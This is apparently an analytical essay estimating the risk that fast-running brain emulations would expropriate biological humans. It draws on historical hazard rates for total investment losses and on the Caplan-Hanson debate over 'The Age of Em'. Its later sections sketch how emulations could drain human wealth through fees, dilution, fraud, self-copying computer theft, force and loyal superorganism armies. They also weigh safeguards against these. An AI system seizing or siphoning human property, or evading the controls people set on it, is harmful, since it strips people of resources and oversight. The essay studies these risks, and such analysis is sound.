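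British landowners lost most of their position even though no one seized their property. In the 1870s some 7,000 people owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and their families filled the House of Lords and most cabinets. Railways and steamships then brought cheap American grain to Europe, and by the mid-1890s British farm rents had fallen by about a quarter. Meanwhile, factories, banks and shipping grew, so land made up a shrinking share of the country's wealth.

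Taxes caused much of the remaining loss. In 1894 Parliament introduced an estate duty on what people left when they died. Its top rate rose from 8% to 40% by 1919 and 80% by 1949. A fortune taxed at 40% on one death and 80% on the next would shrink to 12% of its value, before any growth. The House of Lords tried to block a budget with new land taxes in 1909 and lost its veto over such bills two years later. Many families reduced the duty by giving property away early, but many also sold farms, often to their tenants.

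The courts protected the owners' property titles throughout, and owners who sold got market prices. The state lost almost nothing by taxing estates at death, since such taxes discourage little work. For about three generations, the owners' return after tax and spending stayed below the growth of total wealth, so their share of it fell. Many of the families remained rich. If biological humans' share fell in the same way, most of them could still live well, provided they began with enough.

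### A count of total losses

Individual cases can't show how often owners lose everything, because anyone can choose striking ones. Stock markets offer a sample that somebody else has chosen. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) follows shares and bonds in 35 markets, some of them since 1900. London Business School's guide to the data, also titled *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (2026), lists 28 series that begin in 1900, of which 23 cover single countries and five combine several. Dimson and colleagues describe 21 countries as having continuous investment histories.

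The other two markets are Russia and China, where revolutions wiped out shareholders. Investment Officer also reports that the data include permanent losses, and it names Russia. Shareholders thus lost everything in two of 23 markets, or about 9%, over 126 years.

A more useful figure is the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a loss, given that it has not happened yet. The estimate is the number of losses divided by the number of years in which a loss could have happened. The 21 surviving markets contribute 21 × 126 = 2,646 years, Russia 18 and China 50, for a total of 2,714. Two losses in 2,714 years is a rate of 0.07% a year, or about one chance in 1,400.

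Bondholders did worse, because inflation can destroy the value of a fixed payment while the market stays open. In Germany and Austria, both in the sample, hyperinflation in the early 1920s left government bondholders with practically nothing. Inflation in Japan in the 1940s also destroyed nearly all the value of government bonds.

| What counts as a total loss | Losses | Years at risk | Hazard rate per year | Chance in a century |
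|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders lose everything (Russia, China) | 2 | 2,714 | 0.07% | 7% |
| Government bondholders lose practically everything (also Germany, Austria) | 4 | 2,509 | 0.16% | 15% |
| The same, with Japan | 5 | 2,433 | 0.21% | 19% |

These rates are very rough. The first row is based on only two events, so its standard statistical range runs from about 0.01% to 0.27% a year. The two events were also not independent, since the Soviet Union supported the Chinese revolution. Large partial losses were much more common than total ones. Dimson and colleagues report that shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% of their real value several times, though a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds never lost more than half.

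A more serious problem is that the count covers whole markets, while the danger to biological humans is that emulations might single them out. Germany counts as a survivor in the first row, yet between 1933 and 1945 the Nazi state took nearly everything German Jews owned, through forced sales, special taxes and finally confiscation. Other Germans went on trading shares in the same firms and using the same courts.

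Assadi draws a hopeful lesson from that period. He cites Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. As Assadi says, persecution spread further than Niemöller had expected, but fear that it would spread did not stop the regime in time to save its first victims.

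Estimating a hazard rate for single groups of owners would require a list of every group, including those that were left alone. The rate is probably several times higher than the rate for whole markets. It must be at least as high, because a revolution that ruins all shareholders ruins every group among them.

### What the survivors leave out

Long records of investment returns tend to come from places where investors did well, which makes property look safer than it was. William Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion tried to measure this survivorship bias by collecting share prices from 39 markets, including some that no longer existed. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) reports that an index of each market since its last interruption rose by 5.35% a year between 1921 and 1995. When they added the markets that had failed, and assumed that each lost half its value, the figure dropped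 to 4.74%. Over the whole period, an investor who looked only at the survivors would have expected to end up with about 50% more money than the fuller record implies.

The difference between countries was much larger. In the published version of *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) found that American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, against a median of 0.8% elsewhere. Leaving out dividends, American shares became about 24 times as valuable, while shares in the median country nearly doubled. Most of the shortfall came from slow growth, war and inflation rather than confiscation, but it still left the owners poorer. Hanson passed on the abstract of the first version in *Some Econ Pessimism?* (Hanson 1997), an e-mail he wrote a year before his paper on machine intelligence and growth.

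Some losses never enter the data. Morningstar (2020) mentions a colleague who has Chinese railway bonds from around 1900 framed on her office wall. The bonds are presumably worthless, and the usual estimates of historical bond returns leave them out because nobody has the prices. The Dutch water-board bond is well known because it still pays. Only a few like it do, and there is no full list of the perpetual bonds that lenders bought in the same century, so its survival can't be used to estimate how often such bonds lasted. Old colleges are similarly weak evidence unless someone also counts those that closed, such as the ones in Paris.

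### How closely the cases match

Hanson's retirees would be rich, unarmed, slow and no longer needed. None of the historical owners was slow in his sense, so the table compares them on the other three traits and on whether they shared courts with those who could rob them.

| Owners | Rich | Unarmed | No longer needed | Shared courts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | In land | No | Yes, in the settlers' eyes | No | Lost all their land in about 30 years |
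| English monasteries | Yes | Yes | Many people thought so | Yes | Lost everything in four years, with pensions for most monks |
| Russian landlords and shareholders | Yes | Some fought | Partly | Until the revolution | Lost everything |
| Chinese landlords | Locally | Mostly | Mostly | Until the revolution | Lost most of their land, and often their lives |
| British landowners | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Yes | Lost much of their share in about 70 years |
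| Oxford and Cambridge colleges | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Kept their property |
| Pensioners today | As a group | Yes, but they vote | Yes | Yes | Keep most of it, with some cuts |

The monasteries are the closest match. Reformers had persuaded many people that prayers for the dead did nothing, so the monks' main service had lost its value, but their estates were still valuable. The colleges had the same kind of property and the same courts. The clearest difference is that the Crown still wanted what the colleges produced. Shared courts seem to have affected how owners lost their property more than whether they lost it. Through these courts, the monks got pensions and the British landowners got time and a fair price, while the Tasmanians, who had no such courts, got none of these.

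Japan's samurai are another close match, though they were armed. They were a hereditary warrior class, but by the 1870s the government had a conscript army and no longer needed them. It still owed them stipends that took about a third of its spending. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with interest-bearing bonds, which gave most of them a smaller income. Some rebelled the next year and lost, and inflation then reduced the value of the bonds. The government remained creditworthy and went on to borrow abroad.

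Most of these owners had some warning. In the 1530s monks hid their silver and granted long leases to friends. Russian aristocrats sewed jewels into their clothes and left. Falling share prices were another warning. According to NBER, markets that later disappeared fell by 27% in the year before they closed, compared with 16% for those that eventually reopened. A biological human would have much less time to react, because emulations could debate a seizure for most of a subjective year and carry it out, all while she slept.

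## The chance of expropriation when centuries pass in a year

Historically, shareholders have had about a 0.07% chance per year of losing everything. Over a thirty-year retirement, that adds up to about 2%, which most people would accept. But emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience 30,000 years in that time, and over so long a period even a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty. Bryan Caplan raised this problem in his 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*.

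### Half a percent per generation

Caplan supposed that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, or taking its property without fair payment. Because emulations experience millennia in one human year, he wrote, the chance per human year is around 40%. The first biological humans to meet emulations would live to see the seizure, even though the emulations would remember it as the end of an age-old order.

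If *p* is the chance in one generation and *n* is the number of generations, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5% and *n* at 100, humans have a 39% chance of losing their property. Caplan must therefore have assumed about 100 generations a year, although he doesn't say how long a generation lasts. At a speed-up of 1,000, each would last ten subjective years. If a generation instead lasts 25 years, roughly the human figure, a calendar year contains 40 and the chance of loss falls to 18%. Hanson's wording is more modest than Caplan's. He writes in *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on Overcoming Bias, that typical emulations may experience millennia during the whole era, which lasts a year or two.

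Even 25 years may be the wrong length for a generation, since emulations don't need to raise children to replace themselves. The nearest equivalent may be a career of about a subjective century. That would mean ten generations, and a 5% chance of expropriation, in each calendar year.

| Length of a generation, in subjective years | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation in one year | In a two-year era | In an 80-year human lifetime |
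|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (implied by Caplan's figure) | 100 | 39% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% | 98% |

If a generation lasts 25 years, a child born at the start of the era would have about a one in nine million chance of reaching eighty before an expropriation happened.

Caplan gives no evidence for the 0.5%, which he offers as a deliberately low figure. It does look low beside the historical record, where a hazard rate of 0.07% a year adds up to about 1.8% over 25 years. His conclusion is alarming mainly because he assumes that every generation brings a new and equal risk.

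He doesn't expect any of this to happen. In a postscript to the review, he argues that employers would select emulations so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat. He thinks the 40% follows from Hanson's picture of emulations with ordinary human psychology. If docility cut the risk per generation to 0.005%, the chance with 25-year generations would be 0.2% in a year and 15% in an 80-year lifetime. Hanson can't easily use this defence, though, because he replied that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers but would still have much in common with them, and that extreme submission was implausible.

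### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had misread him as trying to offer more reassurance than he could. "A reasonable hope", he wrote, is quite different from "don't worry". He could offer few guarantees, but thought it would have been remiss not to tell readers about the hope. He had also made clear that he could say little about what might happen after the year or two of the era, even if humans survived it.

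This limits the claim to a period much shorter than a human lifetime. With 25-year generations, the relevant chance of expropriation becomes 33% rather than almost 100%. A two-in-three chance of keeping one's property could fairly be called a reasonable hope, though few people would willingly retire on those odds. Hanson didn't dispute the multiplication or propose a different risk per generation.

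Caplan noticed the omission. In his rejoinder at Econlib, he wrote "Never mind 'guarantees'" and asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's next post, *My Questions For Bryan* at Overcoming Bias, discussed how critics should score the book's hundreds of forecasts and did not return to the 40%. Hanson asked Caplan to rank the forecasts' accuracy against what other social science professors would manage, and Caplan put him at the 20th percentile.

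In the same rejoinder, Caplan also overstated his own result. He wrote that, by his argument, emulations were likely to wipe out biological humans one year into the era. But his figure was only 40%, and it was for expropriation, not extinction. Emulations could take every share and bond that humans owned but leave them their farms, or pay them a pension, as Henry VIII paid the monks. Still, expropriation would make humans easier to wipe out, because those without wages or property would depend entirely on what emulations chose to give them.

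### How much human extinction would matter

Around the same time, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of emulations as Hanson describes it, and the same age if it ends in human extinction within one calendar year (Econlib, 2016).

Hanson first said that he wrote the book as an expert on facts, so his values should not affect anyone's view of its quality. He took the questions to be about the value of the entire future. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans continued without any AI until they naturally went extinct, and a 5 to one that reached the stage of emulations with a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans went extinct a year later, he rated that future 4.9.

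Caplan wrote at Econlib that this was what he had expected and feared, and that it explained the book's lack of interest in mankind. He was not at all worried that robots would kill everyone, but he thought that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even an infinite population of emulations would not make up for it. In the comments, Hanson protested that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE" harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is. He also thought Caplan's horror made sense only to people who believe a mind must be made of the right atoms to have moral value.

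Hanson says that a loss of a tenth of a point could be enormous, but it is only a thirtieth of what he thinks the world gains by reaching the age of emulations. On his ratings, a 40% chance of human extinction would lower the value of the future by 0.04 points, and even certain extinction would leave it far better than a future without AI. The size of Caplan's probability therefore makes little difference to whether Hanson would welcome the era, though it matters greatly to anyone who cares mainly about biological humans.

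### Which clock the risk runs on

Caplan's calculation assumes that all the danger builds up in subjective time. This is reasonable for politics, because emulations would argue, form alliances and change their minds at their own speed. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, to dominate the politics of their cities and firms. Each new coalition might decide that humans own too much. Few of the promises Cnut of Denmark made as king of England a thousand years ago still bind anyone. Emulations' sense of kinship with biological humans would also fade in subjective time, if it faded at all.

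But emulations' subjective years might be calmer than ours. Hanson expects most emulations to be at least 50 in subjective age, and he expects older minds to prefer peace to excitement and commit less crime. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else. Such a ruler might keep the same policy towards humans for centuries, but might also take all their property in an afternoon.

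Other dangers, such as new weapons, new industries or a sudden demand for land, come with economic change. They would depend more on how often the economy doubles than on how many years anyone experiences. In an Overcoming Bias post on how long the era could last, Hanson argues that emulations would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling. Ten doublings would therefore take at least ten subjective centuries, which he considers plenty of time for cultural and social change.

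On this reasoning, slower growth would also mean slower emulations. If the economy doubled every 18 months, a speed-up of about 67 would fit a century into one doubling. Caplan's 0.5%, with 25-year generations, would then give a risk of 1.3% per calendar year instead of 18%. But if the era still lasted 24 doublings, it would take 36 years instead of two, and the total risk would be about 38%, slightly more than the 33% in the fast case. Slower growth would give biological humans many more years to enjoy their property without making them more likely to keep it to the end of the era.

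In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson also suggests that each past era had a major cycle lasting about a third of its doubling time: ice ages for foragers, the rise and fall of empires for farmers, and business cycles for industry. If the economy doubled every month, the cycle might last about a week. If there were a 1% chance in each cycle that humans would lose their property, the risk over a year's 52 cycles would be 41%. A 1% chance per cycle could be plausible if each cycle resembled the fall of an empire, but it seems far too high if each resembled an ordinary recession. Hanson calls such patterns crude speculation, and three past eras are too few to tell which kind of cycle to expect.

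Research on larger catastrophes gives a reason to think that fast growth could be safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological development can lower the total risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, because a society spends less time at each level of technology. Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

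The first part of this argument could work against Hanson's retirees. In calendar time, an economy that doubles every month passes through each level of technology 180 times as fast as one that doubles every 15 years. But a month is 83 subjective years for the emulations, so they spend more than five times as long at each level as we do. If the danger builds up in subjective time, it therefore has longer to build up at each level, despite the faster growth. The second part is also less reassuring, since most emulations would be poor and might not want to spend anything on protecting human property.

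Some dangers depend on calendar time because physical things take time to build and move. Emulations that wanted to clear people off farmland in Bolivia would need machines there, and shipping them would take weeks however fast the emulations thought. According to Hanson, even transport across a city would seem very slow to a typical emulation. But this delay protects homes and fields much better than investments. Shares, bonds and bank deposits would be records on computers in the emulations' cities, and emulations could cancel them without building or moving anything.

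A historical hazard rate for expropriation gives very different results on the three clocks. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2024) records two total losses for shareholders, in Russia and China, and the shareholder rate is based on these. If the economy doubled every 15 years over the period the yearbook covers, the rate was about 1.1% per doubling.

| What the risk depends on | Amount in one calendar year | Chance of total loss in one year | In two years |
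|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 year | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Economic doublings, one a month | 12 doublings | 12% | 23% |
| Subjective time at a speed-up of 1,000 | 1,000 years | 52% | 77% |

History can't show which row is right, because a subjective year has always been a calendar year for everyone in the record. The risk is probably a mixture. For investments, most of it seems likely to build up in subjective time, since politics and law are the main threats to them. For people's homes and bodies, calendar time should matter more.

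Part of the danger may not depend on time. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, explains a distinction it traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Caplan treats expropriation purely as a state risk. But biological humans lose their economic and military power only once, and they may be in most danger just afterwards, when they still own nearly everything. Suppose the transition carried a 20% risk and each subjective year after it carried a risk of one in 100,000. Humans would then have a 79% chance of keeping their property for a year and a 54% chance of keeping it for forty years. Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation, with 25-year generations, gives them better odds over the first year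 but far worse odds over several decades.

### If the danger grows or fades

Caplan's formula also keeps the risk constant. Write λ for the hazard rate per subjective year and *t* for the number of subjective years. With a constant rate, the chance that human property survives is

*e* to the power −λ*t*

As Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect*, a process like this is memoryless. Even after a thousand years without a seizure, the next year would be no safer than the first.

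In his summary of the debate at Econlib, Caplan expects the risk to rise because emulations would grow more separate from humans. There are also reasons to expect it to fall. If humans' share of all wealth shrank, seizing their property would bring in less, and courts that had protected it for centuries might have built up rules and habits that were hard to break.

The table starts with a hazard rate of one in 5,000 per subjective year, which corresponds to Caplan's 0.5% per 25-year generation.

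| Hazard rate per subjective year | Chance of expropriation in one calendar year | In two years | In forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 5,000 | 18% | 33% | 99.97% |
| Doubles every 500 subjective years | 35% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Halves every 500 subjective years | 10% | 13% | 13% |

Whether the risk of expropriation falls over time makes a moderate difference in the first calendar year and a decisive one after that. If the risk halves every 500 years of emulated time, nearly all of it passes within two calendar years, and a forty-year-old who still has her savings then will very probably have them at eighty. If the risk stays constant or rises, she has practically no chance of keeping them that long.

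A steady rise for thousands of years seems less plausible than an early rise that levels off. Caplan himself expects emulations to grow apart from humans within a few of their generations, which would take a month or two of calendar time. If this raised the rate tenfold, to one in 500, and the rate then stayed there, human property would have a 13.5% chance of surviving each calendar year.

### When nobody knows the rate

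All these calculations assume we know the hazard rate, or at least its starting value, but one in 500 could only be a guess. The true rate might be one in 50 or one in 50,000. This uncertainty raises the chance of survival above the figure calculated from the average rate, because a very low rate makes survival almost certain, while a very high one can't reduce it below zero.

Suppose emulation society has some constant hazard rate, unknown to us, and our best estimate of it is one in β per subjective year. (β is now a number of years and has nothing to do with the exponent in Hanson's growth model.) Suppose also that we think lower rates more likely than higher ones, with the probability falling exponentially as the rate rises. Averaged over all possible rates, the chance of survival is

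β/(β + *t*)

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits this result to Sozou and applies the reasoning to a lender who doesn't know how likely a borrower is to default. If β is 500, human property has a 33% chance of surviving 1,000 subjective years, compared with 13.5% if the expropriation rate is known to be exactly one in 500 per subjective year. After 2,000 subjective years, the chances are 20% and 1.8%.

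A simpler case shows why the two results differ. Suppose emulations' institutions are equally likely to be fragile, with a one in 100 chance of failing each subjective year, or sturdy, with a one in 10,000 chance. Fragile institutions would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 subjective years, or six calendar months, while sturdy ones would have a 95% chance. If human property is still intact after that time, the institutions are almost certainly sturdy, and the estimated chance of failure in the next subjective year falls from about one in 200 to about one in 6,000.

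Ord calls this an evidential gain in robustness, as opposed to a causal one, because the observer's knowledge has changed over the six months but the institutions have not improved. It would be good news for a biological human who still had her savings in July. But in January she would have faced a 52% chance of losing them by then, and nothing she learned later could reduce that risk. Only a causal gain, such as courts becoming harder to overrule, would make the danger smaller than it was at the start.

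The size of the benefit depends on which rates we consider possible. Ord instead assumes that every rate from zero to some maximum is equally likely. With the same average of one in 500, the maximum is one in 250, and the chance of surviving a calendar year is 25% instead of 33%. He also shows that the benefit eventually disappears if the rate can't be close to zero. Even if everything else were safe, a war that destroyed the cities once in 10,000 subjective years would leave human investments less than a 2% chance of lasting forty calendar years.

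Uncertainty also doesn't help much if the danger grows exponentially. In Ord's example of human ageing, death rates rise so steeply in later life that people who have lived longer don't have longer left to live. If resentment of idle human owners grew the same way, a thousand years of safety would be no reason to expect another thousand.

### The historical rate in subjective time

Both formulas can be applied to the historical rate for shareholders, one total loss in 1,357 years at risk. The table assumes that the danger builds up in subjective time, at a speed-up of 1,000.

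| Assumption about the hazard rate | Chance that property survives one calendar year | Two years | Forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and constant, 1 in 1,357 | 48% | 23% | practically zero |
| Unknown, with β = 1,357 | 58% | 40% | 3% |

The second row is probably a little too optimistic, because it treats the record as only a rough guess. A more careful calculation that gives full weight to all 2,714 years at risk puts the chance of survival at about 53% for one year and 33% for two. Even these figures look more precise than they are, because the historical rate has a statistical range of about 0.01% to 0.27% a year. Across that range, the chance of losing everything in one calendar year runs from about 9% to about 93%.

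The rate is also probably higher for a single group of owners than for whole markets. If it were three times as high, the chance of surviving one calendar year would be 11% with a constant, known rate and 31% with an unknown one. A strong shared legal system could lower the rate, as Hanson hopes, but the English monasteries had one and still lost all their property.

To have a 90% chance of keeping their property through the era's two calendar years, humans would need a constant hazard rate of about one in 19,000 per subjective year, about a fourteenth of the historical rate. For the same chance over the forty years of a human lifetime, they would need a rate of about one in 380,000. A record of 2,714 years at risk is far too short to show whether any human society has ever had a rate that low.

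## Owning assets that faster minds manage

Caplan and Hanson agree that biological humans could own most of the emulations' economy at first, but disagree about what that ownership would mean for them. In his review at Econlib, Caplan imagined foragers and subsistence farmers owning 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He argued that nobody would call them marginal, even if none of them ever ran a company or sat on a board, because they would be very rich and "ultimately in charge". He thought the same of humans beside emulations, and in his rejoinder to Hanson he asked whether it makes sense to feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars.

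Hanson accepted on Overcoming Bias that humans could own most of the emulations' world "for a while" and so decide how its spare resources are spent. He explained that he had used words like "marginalized" because people at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of events. But he was less sure than Caplan that ownership would give humans control. When a reader of Caplan's review assumed that humans would control the emulations from the start, Hanson asked him to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today.

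### Shareholders who meet once in a thousand years

Shareholders in a car maker can ignore the assembly line because other people watch the managers for them. Auditors check the accounts, rival firms look for signs of waste, and courts can remove a board that refuses to leave after losing a vote. All these people work at about the same speed as the managers. In the emulations' cities, the auditors, judges and police would be emulations too. Human owners could have the same rights that shareholders have now, but they would need emulations' help to enforce any of them.

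Managers running 1,000 times faster than their human owners would live 1,000 years between annual meetings. If each director served for 100 subjective years, the tenth director would present the accounts to the owners who had appointed the first. To face their owners once in each subjective year, managers would need a meeting every 8 hours and 46 minutes. If a single firm produced one page of minutes per subjective week, its owners would have about 143 pages to read each day.

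Owners would not need most of this detail if they could compare funds' results and move their money. Hanson makes a similar argument about large organisations, which he considers in effect superintelligences compared with any one person. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that controlling them is hard, "but even so competition between orgs keeps them tolerable." Funds competing for human savings would face the same kind of pressure, unless they all took a similar cut.

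Luck would slow the comparison, though. Suppose a dishonest fund grows 5% more slowly than an honest one while the economy doubles every month, and that luck typically separates two honest funds by 5 percentage points after a year. The gap due to skimming grows in proportion to time, but the gap due to luck grows only with its square root, so the skimming eventually becomes detectable. An investor might wait until the gap due to skimming is twice the typical gap due to luck. She would need about three weeks of results if 5 points is the typical gap after a calendar year, but about 58 calendar years if it is the typical gap after a subjective year.

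Caplan is right that owning a factory without working in it is no misfortune. Simple standing orders, such as spending 1% of profits on hospitals for humans, might also need little supervision. But the owners he has in mind can dismiss a bad manager within months and have other humans to enforce the decision. Hanson's retirees would be more like the beneficiaries of an old family trust, who receive an income but make almost no decisions.

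### How wealth could leak away

*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that biological humans would do quite well if they had some capital, did not multiply too fast, and did not lose too much of their property to theft or clever manoeuvring. The post says these risks do not seem large, without estimating them. However, losses that people now tolerate every year could be ruinous if they recurred every subjective year of the emulated minds.

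Inflation could harm human owners even if emulations bore them no ill will. Central banks today often aim for about 2% a year, and emulations might consider 2% per subjective year just as harmless. That rate would raise prices about fivefold in a calendar month and about 400 million-fold in a year. Anyone who held cash or had lent at a low fixed rate would lose nearly everything to borrowers and to the government that issued the money. Humans would notice within a day, after prices had risen by more than 5%, but many could not sell a long-term bond without accepting most of the loss. Shares and land would mostly keep their value.

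A fund that charged 0.1% of assets per year would be cheap today. But if its managers ran a thousand times faster than humans and charged 0.1% per subjective year, after one calendar year the fee would leave a client with only 37% of what she would otherwise have. She could spot the fee before signing if she asked which kind of year the contract meant. She would have more trouble spotting a manager who slightly overpaid for every investment he bought from a friend, because the losses would look like ordinary bad luck.

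Owners can usually see a tax, because an honest account statement shows the deduction on the day it happens. The proceeds would go to the emulations' governments and whoever they chose to support. A tax on owners who had not worked for fifty years of the emulations' subjective time would apply to every retired human after 18 days. It would also fall on retired emulations, who might help defeat it, so a tax on biological owners alone would meet less opposition.

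Many emulations might sincerely think such a tax was fair. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander pictures humans buying a cheeseburger with money that could keep thousands of emulations in luxury for life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", minds that would gain more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Many moral views forbid stealing from humans to supply such minds. But according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, even these views may oblige humans who create such minds to hand over a large amount of power or wealth, which could be very bad for those humans.

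Dilution is harder to see. Suppose a firm is worth $100 million and has a million shares worth $100 each. The board sells another million to its own managers at $10 each. The firm is now worth $110 million, or $55 a share, so the old owners have lost 45% of their money to the managers. If the firm then doubles in value with the economy over the next month, each share is worth $110. A human owner's statement shows a gain, and she learns of the loss only if she checks how many shares exist. Company law in many countries gives existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, but an offer that stays open for two weeks of the managers' time closes after 20 minutes of human time.

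Fraud could stay hidden even longer. A manager might steal nine tenths of a fund on the first day, invest the rest at the market return, and send out statements as if nothing were missing. If clients withdrew 3% of their stated balances each year, the remaining tenth could cover the withdrawals for about three and a half years. The same is true in a slow economy, but here the era would end before the money ran out. Clients would find out earlier only if many of them asked for their money at once or a trustworthy auditor checked that the assets existed.

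Humans could also lose property overnight because of a change in the law or because of how a court measures time. Many American states treat an account as abandoned after three to five years without contact from its owner, and take custody of its contents. If a city of emulations running a thousand times faster than humans had a three-year rule and counted in its residents' time, a human owner would have to make contact every 26 hours. A new law that required owners to re-register their land within 90 days would give her 2 hours and 10 minutes. If she slept through the deadline, the treasury or a rival claimant would get the property, and the time for an appeal might also run out before she woke up.

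### Who could win an open conflict

The emulations might not bother with such methods if they could easily take everything by force. After debating Hanson at the Soho Forum in 2016, Caplan reported at Econlib that Hanson put the chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation at 30%. In a comment, Hanson said he had meant to say "at most".

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risk from brain emulation is closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise human geopolitics if processor time is easy to steal.

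Stolen computers are especially dangerous because each one can run another thief. Suppose an emulation takes an hour, or 42 subjective days, to break into a computer and start a copy of itself there, and that it and every copy keep doing this. After a day there would be nearly 17 million copies. Biological humans would be exposed even if nobody targeted them, because their shares and bank balances would be records on the same kinds of machines.

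Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulations would be safer if they arrived sooner, because slower processors would make their impact more gradual. At a speed-up of 10, a human who slept for eight hours would miss a little over three subjective days instead of most of a year. They think it may also help if scanning works before neuroscientists fully understand the brain, since there would be more emulations at the start, but they are less confident in this prediction. They tentatively favour open research and software, which would be safer if the computers can be kept secure but possibly more dangerous if they can't.

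Biological humans would have the advantage at first. They would own the computers and power stations. Caplan, whom Hanson quotes in *Caplan Debate Status*, points out that they would also control which brains to copy and the circumstances into which the copies emerge. They could choose people with long records of honesty. Humans' advantage would shrink as emulations took over building and repairing hardware, including the hardware they ran on.

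The emulations' cities would remain easy to damage. A Scientific American article, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, warns that a few big bombs could knock out the entire emulation population if it lived in a few giant cities. Cutting the power or the cooling water might do almost as much harm. But humans' investments would be in those cities, so an attack would make sense only if the emulations were already taking everything. It might also come too late, because a missile that took half an hour to arrive would give the emulations about three subjective weeks to copy themselves elsewhere.

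Shulman gives another reason why such a threat might fail. He imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and one of individuals who care about their own survival. Each can destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A 90% chance of death would deter the individuals. A superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had new hardware, so Shulman thinks it would consider the loss no worse than everyday deletion. It could also fill an army with copies of a single mind and regularly swap them for fresh ones, so no soldier had time to change sides.

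Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution has long selected for people who fit into loyal teams, so making minds even more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. Less flexible thinking would be a serious handicap for a general or a weapons designer, but perhaps not for a guard.

Humans would probably keep their territory longer than their other advantages. Billions of them already live on it, and machines sent to seize it would still take weeks to arrive. However, if the emulations had 1,000 armed machines and could double that number every month, they would have about four million after a year. They could also stop supplying the fertiliser, medicines and spare parts that distant human towns relied on. Biological humans would therefore be best able to defend themselves in the first months, when they would probably also own the largest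 share of the economy.

### Safeguards and their weak points

A biological human could hire an emulation as a trustee to watch her managers at their own speed. At Slate Star Codex's example price of $100 for a year at human speed, a trustee that ran 1,000 times faster would cost $100,000 per calendar year. A thousand families could share one for $100 each. Keeping the trustee loyal for centuries is harder. Shulman's superorganisms would save a copy of a mind whose loyalties they had thoroughly tested, run new copies for a limited time, and delete each one before its values changed. Families could do the same and replace their trustee every subjective year, or about every nine hours.

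But a fresh trustee would know nothing about events after its mind was saved. After a calendar month, it would have to learn 83 years of new law and business from its predecessors' notes, which any of them might have falsified. Several trustees copied from unrelated people would be harder to corrupt. Shulman describes a similar arrangement for enforcing treaties between superorganisms. Each side supplies members of a joint inspection team, and any member can raise the alarm independently. Using several trustees would protect humans less well if all the trustees' families stood to gain from keeping quiet.

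Paying managers by results would encourage them to earn more for their clients, but the clients would still need someone to check the results. Firms today often hold back part of a manager's bonus for several years in case the profits turn out to be false. If a bonus were held back for one calendar month, the manager would wait 83 subjective years for it, and most managers would be at or near the end of their careers by then. The contract could instead pay the manager's clan, which would still be there to collect the money, but the clan might earn more by serving the people who were cheating the client.

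Spreading investments across many cities, firms and types of property is a good defence against a single thief or a single bad government. Someone with a tenth of her wealth in each of ten cities loses 10% if one of them turns hostile. She could lose much more if the other cities follow, and the emulated minds there would have years of subjective time to study the results before she had read the news. Diversification also weakens Caplan's claim that humans would be in charge, because an investor who holds a tiny part of every firm has practically no say in how any of them behaves.

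Another safeguard is a minimum notice period, measured in calendar time, before any law that affects property can take effect. Thirty days would give humans time to read a bill, take advice and object, but for the emulations the wait would be 82 years. They would demand exceptions for emergencies and could then call almost anything an emergency. A notice period of one day is more realistic. It would delay the emulations by 2.7 years, which is not unusual for a constitutional change today, and it would stop them from passing a law and putting it into effect while humans slept. But notice would not stop a bad law or ensure that humans could avoid it by selling their assets. If everyone heard on Monday that the emulations would confiscate human shares on Tuesday, hardly anyone would buy those shares.

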